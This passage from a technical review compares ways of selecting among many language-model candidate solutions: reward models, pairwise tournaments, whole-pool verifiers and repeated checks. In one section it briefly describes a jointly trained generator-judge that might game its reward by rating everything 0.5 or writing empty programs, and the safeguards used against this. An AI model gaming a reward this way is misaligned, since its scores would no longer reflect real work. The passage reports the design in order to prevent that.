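Random labelling would rarely find these solutions. Suppose one in a thousand solutions to every problem is wrong but scores near the top. A random set of 75,000 solutions, the size of PRM800K, would contain about 75 of them. If the team instead drew 1,000 solutions to each of 12,000 problems and labelled only the highest-scoring wrong solution to each, they would find about 7,600 by labelling 12,000 solutions. Retraining matters in principle because the corrected PRM will give high scores to different wrong solutions, which the old labels may not cover.

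Lightman and colleagues tested this method only on their small models, again using the large PRM to label solutions. They trained a small selector PRM on one solution per problem and used it to score 1,000 solutions per problem. They filled 80% of each training set with the wrong solutions that scored highest, and the other 20% with the highest-scoring solutions left, right or wrong. From the trend lines, they estimated that this selection is about 2.6 times as data-efficient as labelling randomly chosen solutions.

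The gain is large, but they measured it only at N = 500. It shows that choosing convincing wrong solutions makes a better verifier for a given labelling budget, but not that doing so delays or prevents a decline. The largest set, with 200 solutions per problem, did slightly worse than the trend predicted. Their best explanation is that 200 out of 1,000 is too large a share of the pool, which leaves too little variety for selection to help as much.

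In the small test, the process became unstable when the researchers retrained the selector between rounds, and they couldn't find out why. The resulting verifiers were no better than those from a single round. The researchers still expected some form of retraining to help but had no concrete evidence for it, so it's unclear how much the retraining loop contributed to the 2023 result.

Training on convincing wrong solutions also can't be the only source of the PRM's advantage, since step labels still gave better results in the small-scale comparison where every verifier was trained on randomly sampled solutions. We don't know how much the convincing wrong solutions added to the PRM's lead in the large experiment, because the verifiers there were also trained with different labels.

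### More problems or more solutions?

The variety of problems in the training data also seems to matter more in larger pools. Hou and colleagues trained reward models on up to 11,000 mathematics questions. For some training sets, they used every question and sampled between 5 and 40 solutions to each. For others, they kept 40 solutions per question and used between an eighth of the questions and all of them. Five solutions to every question and 40 solutions to an eighth of the questions both give about 55,000 training examples, which allows a comparison at equal size.

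For the same total number of training examples, covering more questions consistently worked better than including more solutions per question. The advantage was larger when the reward model chose from 64 candidates than when it chose from 4. This is one of the cleaner data comparisons because only the spread of examples across questions changes. Two candidate counts are too few to trace a curve, but they do show that the choice of data affected how much the verifier gained from extra samples.

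Chen and colleagues compared PRMs trained on three datasets over a range of N, using 400,000 examples from each dataset. The first two were PRM800K and Math-Shepherd, which has automatic step labels. The third combined them and kept only steps where several language models agreed on the location of the error. Accuracy rose with N, and the PRM trained on the combined set was the most accurate. Chen and colleagues credit both the diversity and the quality of the data, but the experiment can't separate the two effects because the combined set has both more varied sources and cleaner labels.

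In their experiment with computer programs, however, training a PRM on in-domain data did not reliably improve selection. They trained one 72-billion-parameter PRM on mathematics and another on code, then used both to select programs from three generators on four coding benchmarks. The mathematics PRM did better in 8 of the 12 comparisons, the code PRM in 2, and they tied in the other 2. One possible reason is that language models had labelled the code data, perhaps less accurately than people had labelled PRM800K.

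### When the verifier and generator don't match

A verifier is usually trained on answers from particular generators, and another generator may make mistakes that are missing from that training data. PRM800K's poor results on a model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1 might be one example. Hou and colleagues tested for this directly by training reward models on answers from GLM models, then using them to select answers from both a GLM model and Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

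Changing the generator did surprisingly little harm. Accuracy generally kept rising with N for both generators, although some curves fell on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. On mathematics, the PRM was still mostly better than the ORM with Llama's answers. The PRMs had step labels only for mathematics. On GPQA, the 9-billion-parameter PRM performed very badly with both generators, while the 32-billion-parameter one was comparable to the ORM. So a change of subject seems to have done more harm than a change of generator. A larger PRM didn't always help, though. On LiveCodeBench with 64 candidates, only the smaller PRM beat its ORM.

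In geometry, harder problems were enough to flatten the curve. Yue and Qu used the same 7-billion-parameter verifiers on the 184 hard problems and on 441 others, nearly all of which an existing geometry solver had failed to solve:

| | 2 candidates | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 184 hard problems: coverage | 44.0% | 55.4% | 67.9% | 79.4% |
| 184 hard problems: weighted vote | 40.8% | 46.2% | 50.0% | 53.4% |
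| 441 harder problems: coverage | 37.6% | 49.5% | 60.3% | 68.9% |
| 441 harder problems: weighted vote | 32.9% | 36.8% | 37.9% | 38.0% |

On the harder set, going from 8 to 16 candidates adds more than 8 points of coverage but almost no accuracy. The verifier is the same in both halves of the table, so its size can't explain the difference. However, the halves differ in several ways, including the generator and the difficulty of the problems.

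Retraining on the harder problems raised accuracy on them but lowered it on the original ones. Yue and Qu used 300 of the harder problems for training and tested on 81 others. A verifier trained to rank candidates for the same problem scored 44.4%, compared with 39.5% for the original verifier, a difference of only four problems. Its accuracy on the original 184 problems fell by more than 9 points. When three-quarters of the training data came from the older problems, the gain remained and the loss shrank to about 4 points.

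They also tested whether a verifier works better when it is built from the same base model as the generator. They used three base models in every combination and trained all the verifiers on candidates from all three. A shared base model gave an advantage of 1.1 points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 3.0. The verifier's base model may not matter much if the training data already cover the generator's mistakes.

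### Training one model to do both

The problem is harder when the generator is still learning, because its mistakes keep changing. Singh, Li and colleagues (2026) address this in *V1* with V1-PairRL, which trains one model to write and judge solutions at the same time. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model this way on about 24,000 programming problems.

At each training step, the model writes several programs for a problem, and a set of tests shows which ones work. The model then rates two of its own programs side by side, and the ratings are converted to a scale from 0 to 1. A working program should get 1 and a broken one 0. The model earns credit only for ratings within 0.2 of the correct value, and closer ratings earn more. For a working program, a rating of 0.9 earns the model 0.9, but a rating of 0.7 earns nothing.

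The cut-off stops the model from getting easy credit by rating everything 0.5. Singh and colleagues also train the judge only on pairs with at least one working program. If both programs could be wrong, the model might learn to write empty programs, which are very easy to judge correctly. Problems like these can make repeated retraining go wrong, though nobody has shown that they caused the instability in the 2023 experiment.

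All the selection tests used 16 candidates, so they don't show how accuracy changes with the number of candidates. On one version of LiveCodeBench, V1-PairRL reached 53.9%, compared with 47.4% for a model trained to write programs and judge them one at a time, but the two models differed in both their training and how they selected an answer. Joint training also beat ordinary reinforcement learning when both models selected by pairwise comparison, but the generator had changed too. The jointly trained model was already 2.7 to 8.7 points more accurate on a single try.

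The most informative comparison varies only the source of the judge's training examples. One version of the model trained on judging programs it had just written, and the other on judging programs the original model had written before training began. Training on the newly written programs gave higher accuracy on all three programming benchmarks, with the same selection method and number of comparisons. This is fairly direct evidence that a verifier benefits from learning on its generator's current mistakes. However, the same model writes and judges the programs, so some of the gain could come from writing better programs rather than judging them better.

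## Does comparing candidates with one another keep selection improving?

Pointwise verification judges each candidate alone, while pairwise verification picks the better of two candidates for the same problem. There are already signs that pairwise verification helps. Gemini's entire lead over majority voting on MATH came from comparing the top few candidates, and V1-PairRL learned to judge its own programs in pairs. With comparisons, a single high score no longer decides the result. Under the right conditions, a tournament among candidates gets arbitrarily close to 100% accuracy, even if the verifier misjudges 30% of the matches.

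### What a comparison adds

Guan and Du (2026), in *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection*, give an example of how a disagreement between two solutions can expose a mistake. The task is to count the ways to arrange the numbers 1 to 7 around a circle so that no two neighbours have a product above 20, with rotations counted as different. One solution fixes the position of the 7 and finds 8 arrangements. The other finds the same 8 but allows for all seven positions of the 7, and gets 56. The first solution looks fine on its own, since 8 is right for a fixed 7. When the two are compared, they differ only by a factor of seven, so the verifier only has to check whether rotations count. Guan and Du gave the pair to five verifiers, each judging a different aspect. Four picked the correct solution, and the fifth, which checked units, picked neither.

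Scores given in isolation also bunch together. Singh and colleagues had a small Qwen3 model rate 16 of its own programs from 1 to 10, one at a time. On one problem, it gave 12 of them a 10, though only 4 of the 16 were correct. The selected program was too slow for large inputs. On another problem, the only correct program got 8 and a wrong one got 10. Pairwise comparison picked a correct program both times.

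Singh and colleagues attribute this to the lack of a common scale. They cite a statistical result that choices between options determine the underlying scores only up to a change of scale. Stretching or shifting the whole scale for a problem leaves the same candidate on top, so this matters less for best-of-N than it may seem. Selection suffers when the verifier's standard changes between candidates, or when candidates tie at the maximum score, as they did here.

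In *OpenDeepThink*, Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026) measured the benefit of comparison on 500 pairs of programs, each with one correct and one wrong. Gemini 3.1 Pro picked the correct program in 86% of the pairs. When it judged the same programs alone, it got both verdicts right in only 59%. This 27-point gap overstates the benefit, because random guessing would score 50% on the first task and 25% on the second. Judging alone, Gemini accepted 96.4% of the correct programs and rejected 62.2% of the wrong ones, so most of its failures were pairs in which it accepted both. If it had picked at random whenever it gave both programs the same verdict, it would have chosen the correct one about 79% of the time, which puts the advantage of comparison closer to 7 points.

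### A knockout tournament

*Provable Scaling Laws for the Test-Time Compute of Large Language Models* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2024) analyses the simplest way to select a candidate by comparison, a knockout tournament. The system draws N candidates and pairs them at random. The verifier picks a winner from each pair, and the winners advance to the next round until one is left, which the system submits. With 64 candidates, this takes six rounds and 63 matches.

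Let p be the chance that a candidate in some round is correct, and c the chance that the verifier picks the correct candidate when the other one is wrong. A winner is correct if both candidates were correct, or if exactly one was and the verifier picked it. The chance that a candidate in the next round is correct is therefore

$$p' = p^2 + 2p(1-p)c$$

Suppose the generator solves a problem 10% of the time and c is 0.7. After one round, p is 0.01 + 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.136. After six rounds it is about 50%, and after ten rounds, which takes 1,024 candidates, about 85%. The table repeats the calculation for other values of c:

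| c | N = 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10% | 29% | 65% | 94% | 99.7% | 99.99% |
| 0.7 | 10% | 18% | 32% | 50% | 70% | 85% |
| 0.5 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 0.4 | 10% | 7% | 4% | 3% | 2% | 1% |

Each round raises the share of correct candidates if c is above one half and lowers it if c is below one half, so with more rounds accuracy tends to 100% in the first case and zero in the second. A high solve rate only delays the decline. At c = 0.4, if the generator is right 60% of the time, accuracy drops to 31% with 64 candidates and 16% with 1,024.

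The failure rate, e = 1 − p, follows a similar rule:

$$e' = 2(1-c)\,e + (2c-1)\,e^2$$

Once e is small, the second term is negligible, and each doubling of N multiplies the failure rate by about 2(1 − c). At c = 0.7 that factor is 0.6, so failures fall roughly as N to the power −0.74, and halving them takes about 2.6 times as many candidates. Chen and colleagues' theorem also gives a power law, but with a more conservative factor of 1.5 − c, which is 0.8 here.

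They prove a faster fall if the system also repeats each match K times and takes the majority verdict:

$$\text{failure rate} \le (1-p)^N + \lceil \log_2 N \rceil\, e^{-2K(c-0.5)^2}$$

In this formula, p is the solve rate and e is the base of natural logarithms. The first term is the chance that no candidate is correct. The second is an upper bound on the chance that a correct candidate loses somewhere in the bracket. With p = 0.1, c = 0.7 and N = 64, about 80 repeats per match bring the sum of the two terms down to 1.1%.

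Without the repeats, a knockout eliminates many correct candidates. In the example with c = 0.7, 64 candidates include at least one correct one 99.9% of the time, but a correct one wins the tournament only half the time. A knockout works best when there are several correct candidates, because one can still win after others lose. A single correct candidate among 256 has to win eight matches in a row, which happens only 43% of the time even if it wins each with probability 0.9. A knockout is therefore weak in cases like Problem 11 of the AIME exam, where Gemini's pointwise checks found the one correct answer among 200.

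### The opponents get harder

The theorem requires c to exceed one half for every pair of a correct and a wrong candidate, not just on average. Each round removes the wrong candidates that are easy to spot, so the wrong ones left are increasingly those the verifier is likely to pick.

Take a made-up problem in which 10% of candidates are correct, 85% are wrong in ordinary ways and 5% are wrong but convincing. Correct and convincing candidates both beat ordinary wrong ones 90% of the time. When they meet each other, the correct one wins only 40% of the time. Over random pairs of a correct and a wrong candidate, the verifier is right 87% of the time, which would look excellent in a test. The tournament does this:

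| N | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 10% | 26% | 49% | 54% | 45% | 35% |

Convincing candidates make up 6% of the wrong ones at the start and 96% after six rounds. From then on, c is effectively 0.4, and accuracy falls toward zero. An experiment that stopped at 64 candidates would show only a rising curve that had begun to level off.

Knockout tournaments cope well with wrong answers that are rare and only slightly favored over correct ones. Suppose one candidate in a thousand is wrong. If a wrong candidate beats correct ones 60% of the time, it wins only about 0.6% of tournaments with 1,024 candidates, because it has to win ten matches in a row. If it beats them every time, it wins 64% of tournaments, which is also how often ordinary best-of-N would select an equally rare false positive that gets the top score.

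So it matters whether the verifier's mistakes are random or the same each time it sees a pair. Chen and colleagues found that accuracy hardly changed with the number of repeats per match, as long as each pair appeared in both orders. They attribute this mainly to a setting that made the verifier's output nearly deterministic. Such a verifier is almost always right or almost always wrong about a given pair, which makes the theorem's condition very hard to meet.

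### From knockout to league

Chen and colleagues also propose a league, in which no candidate is eliminated after a single loss. Each candidate plays several random opponents from the pool, and the one with the highest win rate is selected. The league requires some correct candidates to have a higher average win rate against the generator's usual output than any wrong candidate. A correct candidate can therefore lose to a particular wrong one, as long as it wins more often overall.

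In the made-up problem, the league also fails, but narrowly. Correct candidates win 83.5% of their matches on average, while convincing wrong ones win 85%. If the convincing wrong candidates beat ordinary wrong ones only 80% of the time, their average drops to 76.5%. The league then selects correctly as the number of samples grows, but the knockout's accuracy still falls toward zero because correct candidates usually lose to convincing wrong ones when they meet.

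The league can also fail where the knockout succeeds. In one of the paper's examples, the correct answer wins 60% of its matches against each of two wrong answers, so the knockout succeeds. But one wrong answer beats the other 90% of the time, and the weaker one is very common. These frequent wins raise the stronger wrong answer's average win rate to 72%, compared with 58% for the correct answer, so it wins the league.

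With many opponents, a candidate's win rate settles to a fixed number. The league is then best-of-N with the win rate as the score, so its accuracy in very large pools again depends on the upper tail, meaning which candidates have the very highest win rates. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the league would fail if a wrong solution had an unusually high win rate, much as ordinary best-of-N fails when a wrong solution has an unusually high score. They still consider the league's condition safer, because they expect comparisons to be more reliable than separate scores.

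A larger pool gives each candidate in the league more opponents, which makes its win rate a more accurate measure. Pointwise verification can't benefit in this way. This is implicit scaling in the literal sense, since verification itself improves. But the benefit seems to run out quickly. With 16 candidates, accuracy stopped improving once each had been compared with four or five opponents.

Comparing every pair of candidates also provides a guarantee that doesn't depend on probabilities. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (2026) proves that if the verifier judges every pair of a correct and a wrong candidate correctly, the candidate with the most wins must be correct. If B candidates are wrong, every correct one has at least B wins, while a wrong one can beat at most the other B − 1 wrong ones. The margin can be a single win, so one misjudged pair can be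 enough to select a wrong candidate. This happens when the pool has only one correct candidate and it loses to a wrong one that beats all the others.

### Tournaments on exam questions

Chen and colleagues tested both designs on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 72B each wrote half of the candidates and judged half of the comparisons. With the knockout, accuracy rose from 45% with one candidate to 55% with 64. The league reached 53% with 16. On a harder subset of the questions, the accuracy of QwQ-32B, a model trained to reason at length, rose from 60% to 72% with 16 candidates.

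For the same number of candidates, the knockout beat majority voting in every setup except Llama 3.1 alone. The knockout used up to five model calls per candidate and voting used one, but the mixed pair still did better with a knockout among 8 candidates than with voting among 64, which took more calls. The paper doesn't compare the knockout with a verifier that scores candidates separately, so we can't tell whether comparing candidates caused the gain.

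Chen and colleagues also tested the theory more directly. They estimated how often the verifier picked the right winner on each question, giving more weight to later rounds, and kept the questions where this estimate was above 0.5 and the candidates included both correct and wrong answers. In fresh runs on these questions, accuracy rose from 55% to 80% and then levelled off, although under the theorem it should have approached 100%. They note that their estimate is only a proxy for the theorem's condition, and raising the cut-off to 0.6 and 0.7 brought accuracy closer to 100%. This would be expected if some wrong answers could beat the correct ones even on questions where the verifier did well on average.

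The gain from more samples also depended on the subject. On another benchmark, accuracy rose clearly with N on engineering questions for every setup, while on philosophy questions Llama 3.1 gained more than the others. The paper suggests that comparing two chains of reasoning helps when the mistake is in the reasoning, but not when the verifier lacks the relevant fact. Zhou and colleagues found a similar pattern on 82 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. Their system repeatedly ranks candidates by comparison and rewrites the better ones. Over two rounds, accuracy rose in mathematics, physics and biology but fell in the humanities, and dropped overall from 58.5% to 54.3%. Most subjects had ten questions or fewer, so the pattern is only suggestive.

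### Pairs against separate scores

Singh and colleagues test comparison directly against pointwise scoring with their selection method, V1-Infer. In each comparison, the model rates both candidates from 1 to 10, and a win counts for more when the ratings are further apart. Every candidate first gets a minimum number of matches. The method then ranks the candidates and pairs neighbours, as a Swiss-system chess tournament does, so most comparisons are between candidates with similar rankings, and no candidate is eliminated. With 16 candidates, it uses at most 48 of the 120 possible pairs.

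GPT-OSS-20B solved 73.3% of the 165 problems in CodeContests when it chose among 16 candidates by comparing pairs, and 66.1% when it scored each candidate separately, a difference of 12 problems. Pairwise selection raised the small Qwen3 model's result from 39.4% to 46.1%. Gemini 2.5 Flash chose among eight proposed fixes for each of 300 real software bugs, reading only the bug report and the changed code. It fixed 33.3% of the bugs by comparing fixes, 28.3% by scoring them separately and 26.3% by taking the first proposal. The choice of pairs also mattered. On 131 programming problems, V1-Infer solved 76.3%, while random pairs solved 72.5%.

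Pairwise selection also makes more calls, so Singh and colleagues compared the methods using equal numbers of calls. With 64 calls per problem, counting both writing and judging, the small Qwen3 model averaged about 45% on the coding benchmarks when it compared programs and 33% when it scored them separately. But equal numbers of calls don't mean equal compute, since the model has to read two programs for each comparison. The separate-scoring baseline was also weak, because its coarse scale left many candidates tied at the top.

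Results from Zhou and colleagues suggest that a pointwise verifier can select as accurately as comparison if it is given more calls. On the 64 hardest of their programming problems, they checked each of 20 candidates 14 times separately and selected a correct program 26% of the time. With a sparse round of comparisons, four per candidate, they selected a correct program from the first generation of candidates 23% of the time, using 40 calls instead of 280. Their complete system reached 50%, but much of that came from rewriting the candidates. The pointwise baseline reached 41% when it rewrote its candidates too. Zhou and colleagues attribute the remaining 9 points to selection alone, although the two systems were selecting from different rewritten candidates.

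Guan and Du ran the newest of these tests, in November 2026, with Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-8B as generators. In their method, eight candidates enter a knockout, and several verifiers vote on the winner of each match, each judging one aspect such as logical soundness. Each verifier sees the pair in both orders, because language models tend to favour a candidate for its position. The method came first in 14 of 15 combinations of generator and task. One of the methods it beat used verifiers that judged the same aspects but approved or rejected each candidate alone, so the extra aspects can't explain the whole gain.

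### Reading the whole pool at once

A verifier can also score more than two candidates together. Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers*, trained a small network that takes the generator's internal representations of all N final answers together and estimates the chance that each is correct. They also trained a version of the same network that receives only one candidate at a time. The two versions differ mainly in whether they have access to the other candidates, so comparing them is a clean test.

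The generator was a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. With four candidates, the two versions were about equally accurate. The table shows their accuracy with more candidates. "Plus voting" means the single-candidate version with a weighted vote.

| | Single, N = 16 | Single, N = 64 | Single plus voting, N = 64 | Whole pool, N = 16 | Whole pool, N = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
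| MATH | 72.4% | 72.5% | 74.4% | 74.7% | 76.1% |
| OlympiadBench | 49.0% | 46.3% | 52.1% | 51.5% | 53.7% |
| AMC12 | 52.3% | 51.6% | 53.1% | 54.0% | 58.7% |
| AIME | 43.3% | 46.2% | 47.1% | 46.2% | 51.0% |
| Omni-MATH | 31.0% | 31.8% | 31.8% | 32.0% | 35.4% |

Between 16 and 64 candidates, the version given the whole pool improves on all five benchmarks. The single-candidate version drops by nearly 3 points on OlympiadBench and barely changes on MATH, AMC12 and Omni-MATH. This is the most direct evidence so far that giving a verifier the other candidates can make a flat or falling accuracy curve rise.

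Part of the gain comes from a form of majority voting, because the network receives the share of candidates that agree with each answer. Adding votes to the single-candidate version closes most of the gap on OlympiadBench and about half of it on MATH, but little or none on the other three benchmarks. Kim and colleagues also trained a version whose test of whether two answers match was deliberately made no better than a coin flip. Its accuracy on Omni-MATH with 64 candidates was 33.6%, compared with 34.8% for an otherwise identical version with a reliable test. The network therefore doesn't depend on an accurate vote count, though it may have learned to recognise matching answers by itself.

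Comparing candidates wasn't necessary for accuracy to keep rising, either. A simpler network that scored each candidate alone also improved on all five benchmarks between 16 and 64 candidates, and so did a 7-billion-parameter PRM. Both ended with lower accuracy than the whole-pool network, but the simpler network was only 2 points behind on AIME. Kim and colleagues also trained a separate whole-pool network for each value of N, so the whole-pool curve doesn't show that a single verifier can handle increasingly large pools.

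*GenSelect* (Toshniwal, Sorokin et al., 2025) gets a similar effect through prompting alone. A reasoning model reads summaries of up to 16 solutions, groups them by answer, looks for contradictions and picks the one it judges best. For 64 candidates, it picks a winner from each of four groups of 16 and then chooses among the four winners. This takes five calls, compared with 63 for a pairwise knockout.

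The team tested GenSelect on 256 competition problems, with QwQ-32B as both generator and verifier. With 64 candidates per problem, coverage was 85.2%, majority voting scored 68.4%, and separate checks by the same model scored 69.1%. GenSelect scored 72.1% in a single run and 73.4% with a vote over eight runs. The single run got about 8 more problems right than separate checks did, with far fewer calls.

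Group size barely affected accuracy, which in a single run stayed between 72.1% and 72.6% whether the model compared 2, 4, 8 or 16 solutions at a time. Larger groups need fewer calls, but they don't seem to help the verifier select more accurately than it would with a series of pairwise comparisons.

Toshniwal and colleagues also report accuracy for several pool sizes. In the table, majority voting gets twice as many candidates, to make up for the calls that GenSelect spends on judging:

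| | N = 4 | 8 | 16 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, GenSelect | 82.4% | 85.9% | 87.1% | 87.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1, majority voting with 2N | 82.8% | 84.4% | 84.4% | – |
| QwQ-32B, GenSelect | 69.5% | 69.5% | 71.9% | 73.0% |
| QwQ-32B, majority voting with 2N | 66.4% | 66.8% | 68.0% | – |

GenSelect is ahead in almost every case, but its accuracy levels off early. Going from 16 to 64 candidates adds about 1 point for QwQ and nothing for DeepSeek-R1, even though the runs with 64 candidates repeated the selection more times.

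The method also needs a capable verifier. When Kim and colleagues used their 1.5-billion-parameter generator as the GenSelect verifier, it scored 35.6% on AIME with 16 candidates, about the same as majority voting. Their single-candidate network reached 43.3% on the same pools. A weak model may be unable to judge which of two arguments is right even after finding where they differ.

### How large were the pools?

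All of these comparisons of pairwise and pointwise judging use small pools. Guan and Du's main results use eight candidates. Singh and colleagues used 8 or 16 for pairwise selection and went to 32 only for the pointwise baseline. Chen and colleagues, Kim and colleagues, and Toshniwal and colleagues all stopped at 64 for selection among finished solutions. Selection with Cobbe and colleagues' verifier kept improving up to 400 candidates before it declined, so a rise up to 64 is weak evidence of how comparison would perform in larger pools.

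In an analysis beyond their main experiments, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected every pairwise verdict among 40 candidates for each of 10 hard programming problems, then simulated smaller pools and budgets. The best pool size grew roughly as the budget to the power 0.6, so with ten times the budget, it would be best to draw about four times as many candidates and make more comparisons for each. This suggests that extra candidates were still useful at this scale, but ten problems is a very small sample.

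Kim and colleagues tested up to 256 candidates in a different task, where the system stops generating as soon as one answer scores above a threshold. Their network beat the single-candidate verifiers there too. But it processed the candidates in separate groups of 64, so it compared each one with at most 63 others. The system then relied on the highest score across the groups, as ordinary best-of-N does.

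The amount of judging need not rule out a larger test. Comparing every pair of 1,024 candidates would take 523,776 judgments per problem, but a knockout tournament would take 1,023, and GenSelect in groups of 16 would take 69 calls.

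## Does checking each candidate more often keep selection improving?

Zhao and colleagues had Gemini check every candidate 50 times, and its selection accuracy rose with the size of the pool. Lightman and colleagues' process reward model scored every candidate only once, and its accuracy still kept rising up to 1,860 candidates. So accuracy can rise with more candidates without repeated checks. Repeated checks can make it rise faster if the verifier's mistakes vary from one check to the next, but they can't correct a mistake that the verifier makes every time.

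### Mistakes that average out and mistakes that don't

A generative verifier writes a different check each time, so each candidate has some chance q of passing a single check. If a candidate goes through k independent checks, the share it passes varies around q with a standard deviation of √(q(1 − q)/k). For q = 0.8, that is 40 percentage points with one check, 14 with eight and 6 with 50. More checks therefore give a more precise estimate of q without changing q itself.

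Suppose a verifier accepts 30% of wrong candidates on a single check. If every wrong candidate has a 30% chance of passing each time, a majority vote over nine checks accepts about 10% of them. But if 30% of wrong candidates pass every check and the rest always fail, the majority vote still accepts 30%. Checking each candidate only once can't distinguish these two verifiers.

Iyengar gives the exact condition for extra checks to do harm. The system takes a majority vote over k checks of each candidate, with k odd, and submits a random one of the accepted candidates. Let Tₖ be the share of correct candidates that the majority accepts, and Fₖ the share of wrong ones. On a problem with solve rate p, accuracy in very large pools approaches

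$$\frac{pT_k}{pT_k+(1-p)F_k}=\frac{1}{1+\frac{1-p}{p}\cdot\frac{F_k}{T_k}}$$

The number of checks affects this ceiling only through Fₖ/Tₖ. Compared with one check, k checks therefore lower the ceiling exactly when

$$\frac{F_k}{F_1}>\frac{T_k}{T_1}$$

Extra votes make selection worse when they increase false acceptances by a larger factor than true acceptances. An increase in false acceptances is not enough by itself.

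The table shows the ceiling for three made-up verifiers at a solve rate of 50%. The first two columns give the chance of passing one check, and no other wrong candidate ever passes. The last column uses a different rule, which submits the candidate that passes the most checks.

| Correct candidates | Convincing wrong candidates | 1 check | Majority of 3 | Majority of 9 | Most passes out of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
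| 95% | 40% (60% of wrong ones) | 79.8% | 82.5% | 86.2% | over 99.9% |
| 95% | 70% (60% of wrong ones) | 69.3% | 67.9% | 64.9% | 96.3% |
| 70% | 90% (20% of wrong ones) | 79.5% | 80.1% | 81.9% | 34.2% |

The ceiling falls in the second row because nine checks multiply false acceptances by 1.29 and true ones by only 1.05. It rises in the third row, where false acceptances also grow, by a factor of 1.11, but true ones grow by a factor of 1.29.

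Ranking candidates by the number of checks they pass, instead of by majority vote, reverses both results. A majority vote treats a candidate that passes 95% of its checks the same as one that passes 70%, while a count usually ranks the first one higher. Counting makes the second verifier work but makes the third fail, because the third passes convincing wrong candidates more often than correct ones. Zhao and colleagues ranked candidates by the share of checks passed, so their method gains from extra checks only if the candidates with the highest q are mostly correct.

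### Eight judges on two benchmarks

Iyengar tested the condition on answers from Llama 3.1 70B that eight language models had already judged. Each check used the verdict of one randomly chosen model, so nine checks combined verdicts from several models. The table compares nine checks with one.

| | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted | × 1.05 | × 0.75 |
| Correct answers accepted | × 1.03 | × 1.07 |
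| Average ceiling across problems | about 72% for both | 56.9% to 63.8% |
| Change in accuracy | −0.3 to +0.1 points | +1.2 to +4.8 points |

On MATH-500, the extra votes lowered the ceiling on 61% of the problems, but the average ceiling and accuracy barely changed, so the votes were closer to useless than harmful. A third of the 11,015 wrong answers got past at least six of the eight judges. The judges accepted 51% of wrong answers on average, so if their mistakes had been independent, at most about 15% of wrong answers would have got past that many. Much of the error was therefore shared between judges, and voting can't remove shared error.

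On GPQA, the extra votes raised the ceiling for 86% of the problems. The accuracy gain from these votes also grew with the number of candidates, from 1.2 points with 4 candidates to 3.3 with 16 and 4.8 with 64. This is fairly direct evidence that repeated checks can make accuracy rise faster as candidates are added.

Extra checks still use budget that could go to extra candidates. Assuming a check uses as much of the budget as a new candidate, always checking each candidate nine times left accuracy 3.8 points below the best split between checks and candidates on GPQA, and 1.7 points below it on MATH-500. Always checking once left accuracy 2.6 points below the best split on GPQA and 0.1 points below it on MATH-500.

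### Many weak verifiers

If one verifier repeats its mistakes, a different verifier may catch them. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea in Weaver, a system that combines the scores of many reward models and language-model judges. One experiment used 33 of these verifiers, with 7 to 72 billion parameters each. Their accuracy at selecting answers differed by up to 37.5 points, so a plain average gives bad verifiers too much influence. Weights fitted to the true answers beat a plain average by up to 11.2 points.

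Labels for correct answers are usually unavailable, so Weaver estimates each verifier's accuracy from how often the verifiers agree. Suppose half of the candidates are correct and three verifiers are right 90%, 80% and 60% of the time, whether a candidate is correct or wrong. If their mistakes are independent, the first two agree on 74% of candidates, the first and third on 58%, and the last two on 56%. One can calculate the accuracies from these agreement rates if the verifiers are better than chance. Weaver applies the same reasoning to its larger set of verifiers, after discarding the worst ones. It needs labels for only about 1% of the data, mainly to estimate how many candidates are correct.

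In tests by Saad-Falcon and colleagues, Weaver beat plain averaging by 17.1% and majority voting by 13.5%. But its estimate of each verifier's accuracy depends on the verifiers making independent mistakes. Two verifiers that make the same mistakes agree more often, which makes both look more accurate than they are. The eight judges in Iyengar's test came from the data released with Weaver, and they clearly shared mistakes on MATH-500.

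Iyengar also used Weaver's combined score to select answers. On MATH-500, where extra votes did not help, accuracy was between 86% and 93% with pools of 4 to 64 candidates, compared with about 81% for the judges' votes. On GPQA, where extra votes did help, the combined score reached about 43%, below the 46–49% from a single judge's check. This weak result may not hold for every generator or set of questions, since Saad-Falcon and colleagues include a subset of GPQA among the datasets behind their average gains.

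They also trained a single small model (400 million parameters) to reproduce Weaver's combined score. It kept 98.7% of Weaver's accuracy and cut verification compute by up to 99.97%. Many checks can therefore help train a verifier even if the final system scores each candidate only once.

### Splitting a check into smaller questions

A verifier can also check a candidate more thoroughly without repeating the check. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* reports that splitting a judgement into separate criteria and repeating it both improve verification. In *FineVerify*, the model checks each requirement of a search question separately and marks it as supported, contradicted or not found. A candidate's score is the share of requirements marked as supported. Every candidate is checked against the same requirements, which makes the scores easier to compare.

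Wrong answers often meet many of the requirements, so one overall score can hide the requirement that fails. In a small sample, the verifier marked 43% of requirements as supported for GPT-5-mini's wrong answers and 81% for Gemini 3 Flash's. Missing evidence also has to count against a candidate. When the team counted "not found" as support, GPT-5-mini's accuracy with four candidates fell from 60.5% to 50.5%, about the same as with a single try.

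On BrowseComp-Plus, GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose from 49.5% with one candidate to 70.0% with 16. Conditional selection accuracy was already 99.2% with four candidates, so coverage was about 61% at that point, and it must have reached at least 70% by 16 candidates. Nearly all of the rise after four candidates came from new coverage, and the verifier contributed by continuing to select correct candidates when they were available.

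The competing scores were slightly less reliable at selecting a correct candidate when one was available. With four candidates, conditional selection accuracy was 97.6% when the model reported its own confidence and 95.1% when it gave each candidate one overall verification score. These differences are small, but the gap in overall accuracy widened as the number of candidates increased. The comparison may slightly favour the new method, because the team corrected ten of the 200 questions after the method had flagged problems with them.

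### Ranking programs by the model's own verdicts

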